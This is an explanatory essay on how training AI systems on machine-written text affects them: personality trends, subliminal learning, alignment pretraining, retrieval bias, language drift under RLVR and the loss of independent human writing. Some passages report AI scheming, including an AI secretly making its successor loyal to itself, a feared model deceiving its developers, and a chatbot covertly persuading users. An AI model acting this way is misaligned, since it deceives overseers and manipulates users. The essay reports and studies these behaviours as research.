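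S = (O + C + A − N − E + 2) / 5

A model with 0.7 for openness, 0.8 each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, 0.3 for neuroticism and 0.5 for extraversion would score 0.7. Across the 31 models, the score rose by 0.0466 a year on average, or nearly a quarter of the scale over five years. A trend this steep would be very unlikely if scores and release dates were unrelated.

The score is a simple sum, so the rise can be divided among the traits. Conscientiousness (being organised and dependable) accounts for a third of it. Agreeableness, the trait closest to flattery, accounts for a quarter, and lower neuroticism for about another quarter. The trend is therefore partly towards models that describe themselves as reliable and calm, which is different from telling users what they want to hear.

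Post-training could produce the whole trend without any machine-written text from the web. A base model given a questionnaire item about whether it is considerate towards others will continue the text as any of the people in its corpus might, so its answers will be mixed. An assistant trained to be considerate will agree with the item. Chatbots trained on human ratings became common only around 2022, so the later models in the sample had generally received more of this training than the earlier ones, which would have raised their scores.

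Cadei and Internò treat human feedback and machine-written text as separate causes, and they acknowledge that undisclosed details of training may confound the result. They did not measure how much machine-written text any model had learned from. They also combined scores from different questionnaires, so some of the trend could be due to which test each model took. Newer models may also be better at recognising a personality test. Cadei and Internò cite work by Salecha and others, who found that models give more socially desirable answers when longer batches of questions make it clearer that they are being evaluated. A better test would compare base models (those without post-training) trained on web text from different years. The cheerful tone that Dolezal and colleagues found in AI pages makes an effect of machine-written text plausible, but the 31 scores can't show whether there is one.

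### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from text in which no reader would notice it. Cloud and other researchers named this effect *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes took on the obsession and gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

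Cloud and others did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose both start with the same weights, and Δ is the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input x, let g(x) describe how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x)·Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η Σ g(x)(g(x)·Δ), where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this move and the teacher's change is

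η Σ (g(x)·Δ)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, neither toward it nor away from it. This is true for any inputs, including number sequences. If the two models start with different weights, the same change Δ need not produce a preference for cats in the student, and the argument no longer applies.

Cloud and others found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and others later extended it to Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If so, the effect might not carry over to ordinary training, which changes all the weights. This explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company does not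 disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Subliminal learning is therefore a greater concern for a company that tunes a model on the output of another version of the same model than for one that pretrains from scratch on web text. A model pretrained from scratch starts with new random weights, so it shares no base model with the chatbots whose text it trains on. It can still imitate traits that are visible in that text, such as flattery if it appears on many pages.

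### What models learn from text about AI

Many people hope that a model absorbs some human values, such as honesty and a reluctance to do harm, by imitating people who hold them. The alignment worry is that machine-written text will dilute these examples. A later model might then learn about honesty mostly from the stock phrases of earlier assistants, leaving post-training less to build on. This worry assumes that pretraining text has a lasting influence on a model's behavior and that machine-written text is a worse moral example than the human writing it displaces.

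For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the corpus. For one of these models, the documents described AI systems that behave badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, systems that behave well.

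The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI had to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI itself. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The added documents covered the situations in the article scenarios but not those in the textbook scenarios, so the researchers could use the textbook scenarios to test whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations.

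| Text about AI in the corpus | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples still influenced the model after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly on 9 per cent of the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

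The results support the first assumption and count against a general form of the second. People wrote much of the web's discussion of AI, which ranges from science fiction to safety research, yet removing it improved the models' choices. Machine-written documents improved them further, so the text's content mattered more here than whether a person wrote it.

The evidence for harm is weaker. Choosing between the two actions at random would score 50 per cent, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour chose the better action more often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

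The experiment also doesn't address much of the worry about dilution. Tice and colleagues chose the added documents for a purpose, unlike a crawler that collects machine-written pages. The documents made up only 1 per cent of the corpus, so the models still learned what words such as "honest" mean from the rest. The scenarios cover a narrow part of good conduct, mainly whether an AI deceives people or seeks power, so a model could choose well in all of them and still give a one-sided account of a strike.

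Even careful selection may have a drawback. The blog post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model could recognise the added documents as fabricated because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. The model might then draw on a story from its training about a child who rebels after discovering that their parents raised them on a false picture of the world. If it took on the child's character, it might distrust and deceive its developers. As support, the post cites experiments by Krasheninnikov and others in which models learned to give less weight to documents that seemed unreliable.

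One commenter on the post objected that a 2025 study by Slocum and others had found that a source's apparent reliability made little difference to whether models absorbed the claims in synthetic documents. The post's author replied that, in the same study, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile, and that Slocum and others had used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. Another commenter doubted that a model would understand its own situation well enough during pretraining to notice anything wrong, and argued that by the time it could, it would have seen many other kinds of synthetic text and would have no particular reason to resent this one.

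The author concedes that the evidence for the danger is weak, and no one in the discussion points to a model that has reacted this way. The participants agree on one precaution that takes little effort: telling the model during training that the documents are synthetic and why developers added them. This would remove the deception that the feared resentment depends on. Developers could also give extra weight to real documents that show the conduct they want, though there may not be enough of these.

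## Whether search, tools and automatic checks restore contact with the world

Most experiments on repeated training use models that only read and write text. Current commercial models also search the web, run programs and read data from instruments, and developers train them partly on tasks where a program can check the answer. One reply to the argument about machine-written text is that these tools and checks bring in information that no training corpus contains.

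Search, tools and automatic checks restore contact with the world only if their results depend on the facts. A river gauge gives a different reading when the water rises. When a model runs a program, the output depends on what the program does, not on what anyone has written about it. A web page may report somebody's observation, but a chatbot may also have written it from its training data alone, in which case a model that retrieves the page gets only what another model had already learned.

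### Which pages a search finds

A model that uses retrieval usually receives only the few passages that a search program ranks highest. Many of these programs are neural retrievers, which convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how well the numbers match. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions intended to mean the same thing. Five of the retrievers had been trained on questions and passages that people had marked as relevant to them. Each of these five gave the machine-written versions more prominence in its top five results on all 14 collections, although some differences were small. The other eight had no common preference.

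Training on relevance seems to create the preference for machine-written text. Before such training, the retriever SimCSE favoured the human versions in 13 of the 14 collections. After Huang and colleagues trained it on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with the relevant passages marked, it favoured them in none. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports a similar reversal in another retriever, Contriever. On a collection of scientific abstracts, Contriever's score for putting a relevant passage first was 27.7 for human versions and 22.7 for machine versions before this training. After it, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0 respectively.

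It is less certain why retrievers prefer machine-written text. Huang and colleagues found that language models tend to predict both machine-written passages and passages people mark as relevant more easily than other passages. A retriever could therefore learn to treat predictable prose as a sign of relevance. But predictability correlated very weakly with the retrievers' scores (about −0.03), and when Xion and Nejdl measured it with the retrievers' internal representations, it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Huang and colleagues were still able to reduce the preference, either by choosing the training examples more carefully or by removing one component from the retrievers' numerical representations of text.

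These tests compare two wordings of the same content, while a public search engine compares pages that say different things and also considers signals such as links. Graphite suggests, contrary to the tests, that AI-written articles do poorly in search results. Rankers may also differ in which machine-written pages they let through. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a decline in which machine-written pages first crowd out other sources, and low-quality or deliberately harmful pages then get in. In its experiments, a keyword-matching method let through about 19 per cent of the harmful content, and rankers based on language models suppressed more of it.

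Chatbots already use a lot of machine-written pages. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answers to about a thousand questions. A detector classed 38.9 per cent of them as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7 per cent in June.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved documents. The main part of Druck and Smith's study examines what happens when those documents come from the model's own earlier answers. Both researchers work at Graphite, the marketing company behind one of the estimates of how common AI-written articles are. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it has a tool for tracking chatbot prompts, but Druck and Smith have published their raw data.

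The researchers used 1,019 questions. Most asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The researchers left out questions with one correct answer, because answers to those should agree anyway. For each question, they started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from the available documents, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles without changing the content.

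Druck and Smith fed the articles back in three ways. In the "replace all" version, new articles replaced every document in each round. In "replace one", one article replaced one original page. In the "search" version, which they consider the most realistic, they kept the original pages in a pool, added one article each round, and used a search program to pick the ten most relevant extracts. They counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and an advice question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers it checked to be paraphrases.

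Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6 per cent) ended in collapse. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed at the start, before the model saw any of its own articles, and at the end.

| Version | Model | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace one | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace one | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
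| Replace one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

When asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, GPT-5.2 at first named Kai Cenat in all ten answers and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of "replace one", every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Ninja, initially a frequent choice, had disappeared, and xQc had gone from half the answers to all of them. Nine separate runs of the same question ended with different sets of streamers, so much of the outcome depended on chance, as it does when drift removes rare words. Even items named in every first answer dropped out 7 to 10 per cent of the time.

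The loss was also fast. One article, making up 10 to 20 per cent of the documents, was enough to cause collapse on 23 per cent of comparison questions, compared with 29 per cent when every document was the model's own. In the second round, the model cited 38.9 per cent of its own articles, but only 9.4 per cent of the original AI-generated pages and 7.4 per cent of the original human-written pages. This is partly because an article made from an answer to a question answers that question directly. But among documents with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own nearly three times as often as the others.

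Druck and Smith interpret this as a bias towards the model's own work, though they can't tell whether the cause is the article's style or its agreement with the answer the model would have given. They also didn't test articles based on another model's answers. Żatuchin analysed product descriptions and found hardly any preference for a model's own text over other models' text, so such articles might have had much the same influence.

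Druck and Smith tested no remedy, but collapse was rarer in most of the search runs, where the original pages stayed available. In early trials, it was also rarer when the search program cut documents into smaller extracts, which are less likely to contain a complete answer. Collapse was also less common when the first answers to a question were longer and named more things, although the correlation was modest (−0.34 for the number of things named). Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI-generated pages or near-duplicates. A filter for AI text would miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list, and that article could have the same effect.

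These simulations measure agreement, not accuracy, so ten identical answers may all be good. No one published new pages during the rounds, either. On the real web, a streamer who suddenly became popular would get new coverage that a search could find. The results are most relevant to questions that many people ask chatbots but few research independently.

### Several models reading from one pool

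Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, ran a similar loop with three models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The pool began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies (7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative). In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's future prospects. Each model did this 40 times so that the researchers could measure the spread of its answers. They then added one answer from each model to the pool.

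After 60 rounds, the pool contained 200 posts, 90 per cent of them machine-written. A combined measure of the distance between the three models' average answers had fallen from over 20 to about 5, and each model's 40 answers had become almost identical. This happened without anyone retraining the models or removing human posts. The posts were drawn at random, so the effect did not require a search program that favours machine-written text.

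The models would probably have converged somewhat with human posts too. Each model received 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and two large samples from the same pool resemble each other more than two small ones. The narrowing within each model matters more for human viewpoints, because the original posts disagreed about cryptocurrencies and the final answers barely show that disagreement.

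### Training on answers that a program can check

Search can return other models' mistakes, but an automatic check can reject a mistake no matter how many pages repeat it. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) credit RLVR with most of the recent gains in models' reasoning ability.

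In the simplest form of training with automatic checks, a developer gives the model a question with a known answer. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded responses more likely. One common method compares several attempts at the same question. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes responses like the right ones more likely and responses like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

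The quantity that training tries to raise is the probability of the correct answer, which is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π stands for the model's probabilities, z is a chain of thought, and the sum runs over every chain of thought the model could write. Pretraining would penalise the model for each word of z that differed from the text in the corpus, whereas in RLVR the chain of thought matters only if it changes the chance of a correct answer.

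The standard an automatic check applies may still come from people. For school mathematics problems, someone has to write the answer key, and the model would learn any mistake in it. Lean, a widely used proof checker, needs no answer key. A mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and Lean tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The result does not depend on how many web pages assert the opposite. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

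A test suite is a weaker standard. It runs a program on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it checks what the program does rather than how it reads. But it checks only those inputs, so repeated training can favour errors the tests miss, as with any verifier that is partly wrong.

### A theorem that no corpus contained

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In Cheeky Pint's October 2026 interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive discussed the company's internal experiments in proving hard mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes.

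No model could have learned the Navier–Stokes result by imitating a published proof, because there was none. Altman anticipated such a result in 2024, when he asked whether, once a model could prove new theorems, anyone would still object that it only predicts the next token, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2024). The example answers that objection for mathematics. A model that writes proofs is still choosing tokens, but a proof checker accepts or rejects its proofs by a rule that does not depend on how often people have written something similar.

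The counterfactual test for tracking a fact is hard to apply to a theorem, because a theorem could not have been false. It can be applied to the checking procedure instead, since a checker such as Lean rejects a proof that contains a gap. The theorem contains no new observation, in keeping with the data-processing inequality, so an engineer who wants to know how water behaves in a particular pipe still has to measure it.

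### More accurate and less human

Because RLVR does not reward human-sounding working, a model's language can move away from ours while its answers improve. Sullivan and Koller call this language drift, which is unrelated to the drift by chance that removes rare words. They define it as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(r | x) · ln( P(r | x) / π(r | x) )

where r is a whole response, including the working, and P(r | x) is the probability that it would have in human language. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the human ones, and it grows without limit as the model stops producing responses that people do produce. Pretraining on human text pushes it down, since it equals the average extra penalty the model would incur on human responses compared with a perfect imitator.

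Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on this drift. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates complete worked solutions, does set one, because the solutions are a fixed distance from human language. But that limit could be high if the solutions came from another model that had already drifted.

They also prove that loosening any cap on drift would allow a higher expected reward. Greater accuracy can increase drift without making the prose strange. If people get a sum wrong 10 per cent of the time, a model that makes the same errors equally often has zero drift. A model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a drift of 0.14, and one that is wrong once in 10,000 attempts has a drift of 0.60, even if both write ordinary English and differ from people only in being right more often. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from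 the answers, and that the theorem doesn't show how much drift practical training requires.

To see what happens to models' written reasoning, researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, each with both methods and five random seeds. They could not measure human language directly, so they tested how well other models could follow the reasoning. Three chatbots read the first part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed which answer the model would give.

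| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning after RLVR, compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | Harder to follow |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | Harder to follow |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | About the same |

(The first column counts a correct answer even if the untrained model went on to write further questions and answers.)

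RLVR made Llama and Gemma several times more accurate, but their reasoning was harder to follow than that of the versions trained on worked solutions. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, so the drift affected what its words referred to as well as their style. Different RLVR runs of the same model also had more trouble following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each had drifted differently.

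Accuracy and human-like language thus do not always go together, but the experiment provides little evidence that improving one requires worsening the other. Llama and Gemma did even better when they imitated worked solutions, and Qwen gained most from RLVR without becoming harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while the other two had to discover new ways of reasoning. This remains a hypothesis because they tested only three small models on one set of problems, though they also cite evidence from larger systems. When the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero added a penalty for mixing English and Chinese, its written reasoning became more readable but its performance fell.

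Users rarely see a model's full chain of thought, but they have noticed odd prose in its finished text too. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A model that writes this way resembles people less. Its sentences can still be true, but people find them harder to check, especially when the unfamiliar wording is in the reasoning they would need to follow.

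### Where no program can check the answer

Altman has suggested that models might not need human data at all. In 2023 he said things should be all right once a model is "smart enough to make good synthetic data", as quoted in WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* (2025). He went further in April 2026, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, for The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026). Asked about training on synthetic data, Altman replied, "I believe you could get there entirely on synthetic data," according to MediaPost's *Sam Altman's Warning*. He then said that a model trained with no human data could probably surpass human mathematical knowledge.

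A model could plausibly learn mathematics using automatic checks. It could start from axioms, generate statements and attempted proofs, and keep what a proof checker accepts, much as AlphaZero learned games from their rules. People would still have to supply the axioms, and probably some idea of which theorems are worth proving. Similar training could work for programming tasks with good tests and for parts of engineering with accurate simulators, although people would first have to compare the simulators with real measurements.

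Altman's example is about mathematics, so it does not support MediaPost's conclusion from his remarks that reality is "no longer required for capability". A program could check a model's answer about when a town closed its bridge against the council's minutes, but the information would come from whoever took the minutes.

Instruments fill some of these gaps. A gauge can measure a two-metre rise in a river, and a satellite image can show which fields are under water. Neither records why the residents of one street refused to leave, or which lane the locals know will flood first. No one can go back and measure a past event, so the evidence is whatever people wrote down, photographed or remember. For current events, developers can ask a model for a prediction and check it later, but someone still has to count the votes or report the result.

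Automatic checks can't settle questions of value. A program can check whether a model correctly predicts what share of survey respondents supported a strike, but not whether the strike was justified or whether an account of it is fair to the strikers. Developers can ask people to judge these questions, but then they are again training the model on human approval.

Practice on mathematics might help a model reason about accounts of past events, for instance by noticing that two witnesses who give different dates cannot both be right. But it cannot supply new testimony. If neither the corpus nor the web contains an account of a village flood, the model's best answer is that it does not know. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else does not encourage that reply, because a guess can never score lower than an admission of ignorance.

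## Whether human writing can remain an independent reference

Developers still need text from people where no program can check an answer. Mixing human text into every training corpus limits how far models can move away from it, but the calculations behind this approach assume that models don't influence what people write. The approach also requires developers to recognise human text and people to keep writing it.

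### Chatbots' words in human speech

Words that chatbots use unusually often are now common in published writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects several estimates of language model use in scientific writing. One is that authors used a model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Another is that models had modified 22 per cent of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. These figures mostly reflect the use of a tool, because a chatbot's word can appear in an abstract without entering the author's vocabulary. Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have adopted these words, since speakers have to find the words themselves.

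Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied podcasts and later extended the data to April 2026. They used 824,634 episodes that a classifier labelled as spontaneous conversation. They estimated how often people would have said a word without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how far actual use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT used often, was above or below that estimate.

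| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

Use of "delve" began to fall in mid-2024, when newspapers and social media were describing it as a sign of AI writing and newer OpenAI models were using it less. Less conspicuous words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of them.

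*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate, selective shift towards chatbots' words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise in "delve". It warns that some of these words may already have been spreading and that chatbots may only have amplified the trend. Yakura and colleagues tested this by pretending that ChatGPT had come out in earlier months, and found no comparable change.

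They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit persists.

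Writing was becoming more uniform before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained classifiers to guess scientific authors' native languages from their English. The classifiers' scores fell by 10 to 12 points over three periods, but most of the fall coincided with improvements in machine translation around 2016. The further drop after chatbots appeared was not statistically significant.

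Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent external anchor for training. They have evidence that people and models influence each other's vocabulary. But human text can remain valuable as a record of what people observed even if it loses some of its value as a sample of how they talk. For example, a biologist who says "delve" on a podcast while describing an experiment is still reporting what happened in the laboratory.

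### When software suggests the content

Writing assistants can affect content as well as vocabulary. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write a request to their boss for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its most common suggestions included pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival.

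The average similarity between Indian and American essays, measured in the same way as for models' answers, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Some of this rise comes from similarity among the model's own suggestions, which made up 53 per cent of the Indian participants' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. The source of the similarity hardly matters if the essays are used as training data. If an Indian writer names pizza because the software suggested it, the essay is poor evidence of what people in India like to eat.

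Asking a model to edit a finished draft doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how humans and models edited human-written essays in response to feedback. The models changed the style throughout and also altered the argument.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Unlike a model in training, people can choose where to look for information. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people to test when that choice protects what a society knows. The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve whose tails stand for unusual knowledge. In each round, a person can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from an AI system, or do nothing. The AI system's draws always fall within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle.

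The latest 100 draws, from either source, make up public knowledge. People earn more if their draw brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so rare knowledge should become more rewarding as it gets scarcer. But they have to estimate the reward from earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know, and draws from that range.

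Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI draws cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson calculates that the gap was 2.3 times as large with the 20 per cent discount as with no discount.

These numbers depend heavily on how narrow the AI system is. Cutting a normal distribution at 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the mean removes about 45 per cent of it. Peterson found a minimal effect with a cut at two standard deviations, which removes about 5 per cent. Models' answers vary less than people's, but nobody has shown that they omit nearly half of human knowledge. Without new generations, the tails became thinner but the loss did not keep growing. People who quickly updated their estimates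 of the rewards preserved more of the tails.

How people respond to a bad answer also matters. Le describes a related simulation by Collins and others of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not leave a population better off, because those who copy depend on others to keep their knowledge up to date. The paradox persisted when an AI system was added as a source to copy from, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

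### Beliefs that go round in a circle

The people in Peterson's simulation don't affect the AI system's output. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) add this influence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suggest that models learn people's beliefs and repeat them to users, who mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Developers then train the next model on the strengthened beliefs, and the cycle repeats until a whole population holds a false belief too firmly for new evidence to change it.

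In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes a new, imprecise measurement in each round. The people report their estimates and their confidence to the AI system, which combines the reports and sends the result back. The AI system gives each report a weight λ₁, and people give its answer a weight λ₂, where 1 means taking it at face value. The estimates approach the truth if

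(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and fail to do so if the product is greater than 1.

Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI system and back, it is multiplied by the number of people times both weights. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, that factor is 1.21, so one unit of confidence becomes 6.7 units after ten round trips and more than 13,000 after fifty, although the trips add no evidence. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh the errors of the first few rounds.

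The theorem shows that the group misses the truth but not by how much, and a small error might do little harm. It also assumes that people never talk to one another and never account for the fact that they are hearing their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking would work against lock-in, as would abilities that models gain from sources other than people.

They also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions on topics such as population decline. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. However, the researchers told each simulated person how much to trust the authority, and copies of one language model may agree more readily than people would.

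Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

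### How far people's beliefs move

The lock-in model depends on λ₂, the weight people give to what an AI system tells them. Some experiments suggest that this weight is substantial. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI system. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time.

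*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about political and social questions while an assistant offered one-sided suggestions. A survey afterwards showed that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

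These studies measured opinions during or soon after a task that showed everyone the AI system's view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

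The result shows that the chatbot's arguments had little effect in ordinary use. It doesn't show that they were weak, because the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues more broadly that AI systems now persuade people better than expert humans do in studies, yet there is no sign of comparable persuasion outside them. Neither the result nor Tadepalli's point rules out influence on questions where people have no opinion to defend, such as which restaurant to try or which of two synonyms to use.

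Partial influence weakens human text as an anchor without making it useless. With unslanted human text, the slant a model learns settles at b(1 − h)/h, where h is the human share of every corpus and b is the slant each model adds. If people's writing instead takes on a fraction c of the slant that models have learned, the models' slant settles at

b(1 − h) / (h(1 − c))

If half the corpus is human, this is b when people are unaffected, 1.1b when c is 0.1, and 2b when c is 0.5. It grows without limit only if people adopt the whole slant. If people avoid a habit because they associate it with chatbots, c is negative and their writing corrects the models more strongly. This may have happened with "delve". Nobody has measured c, and it probably differs between vocabulary, opinions and reports of events.

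### Sorting human text from machine-written text

Developers who want to give human text extra weight have to identify it first. One method is to watermark machine-written text by adding a hidden statistical pattern as the model generates it. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and others published in 2023, a program uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more probable. Anyone who knows the rule can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

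If half the vocabulary is green, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text might have 140, which a person would reach by chance less than once in 100 million texts. If an editor then replaces half the tokens, the remaining half contains about 70 green tokens and the editor's half about 50, for a total of 120. A person would reach 120 by chance about once in 430 texts, so a filter strict enough to catch the edited text would also discard more than two million of every billion human-written texts.

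Watermarks also require the developer's cooperation. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can turn the watermark off, and paraphrasing the text with another model can remove it.

Provenance records instead document where a text came from. A writing program could attach a digitally signed note that states who wrote a document, when, and with what help. Such a record could handle jointly written text better than a watermark. The website in Agarwal and colleagues' study, for example, logged each suggestion a participant accepted, so the researchers could calculate how much of each essay came from the model. But the record doesn't capture a model's influence on the words people type themselves, and it can't show whether they are copying from a chatbot on another screen. The note is also lost when someone pastes the plain text elsewhere. Readers therefore can't infer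 anything about the author from a missing record, and a developer who kept only documented text would lose most of the web.

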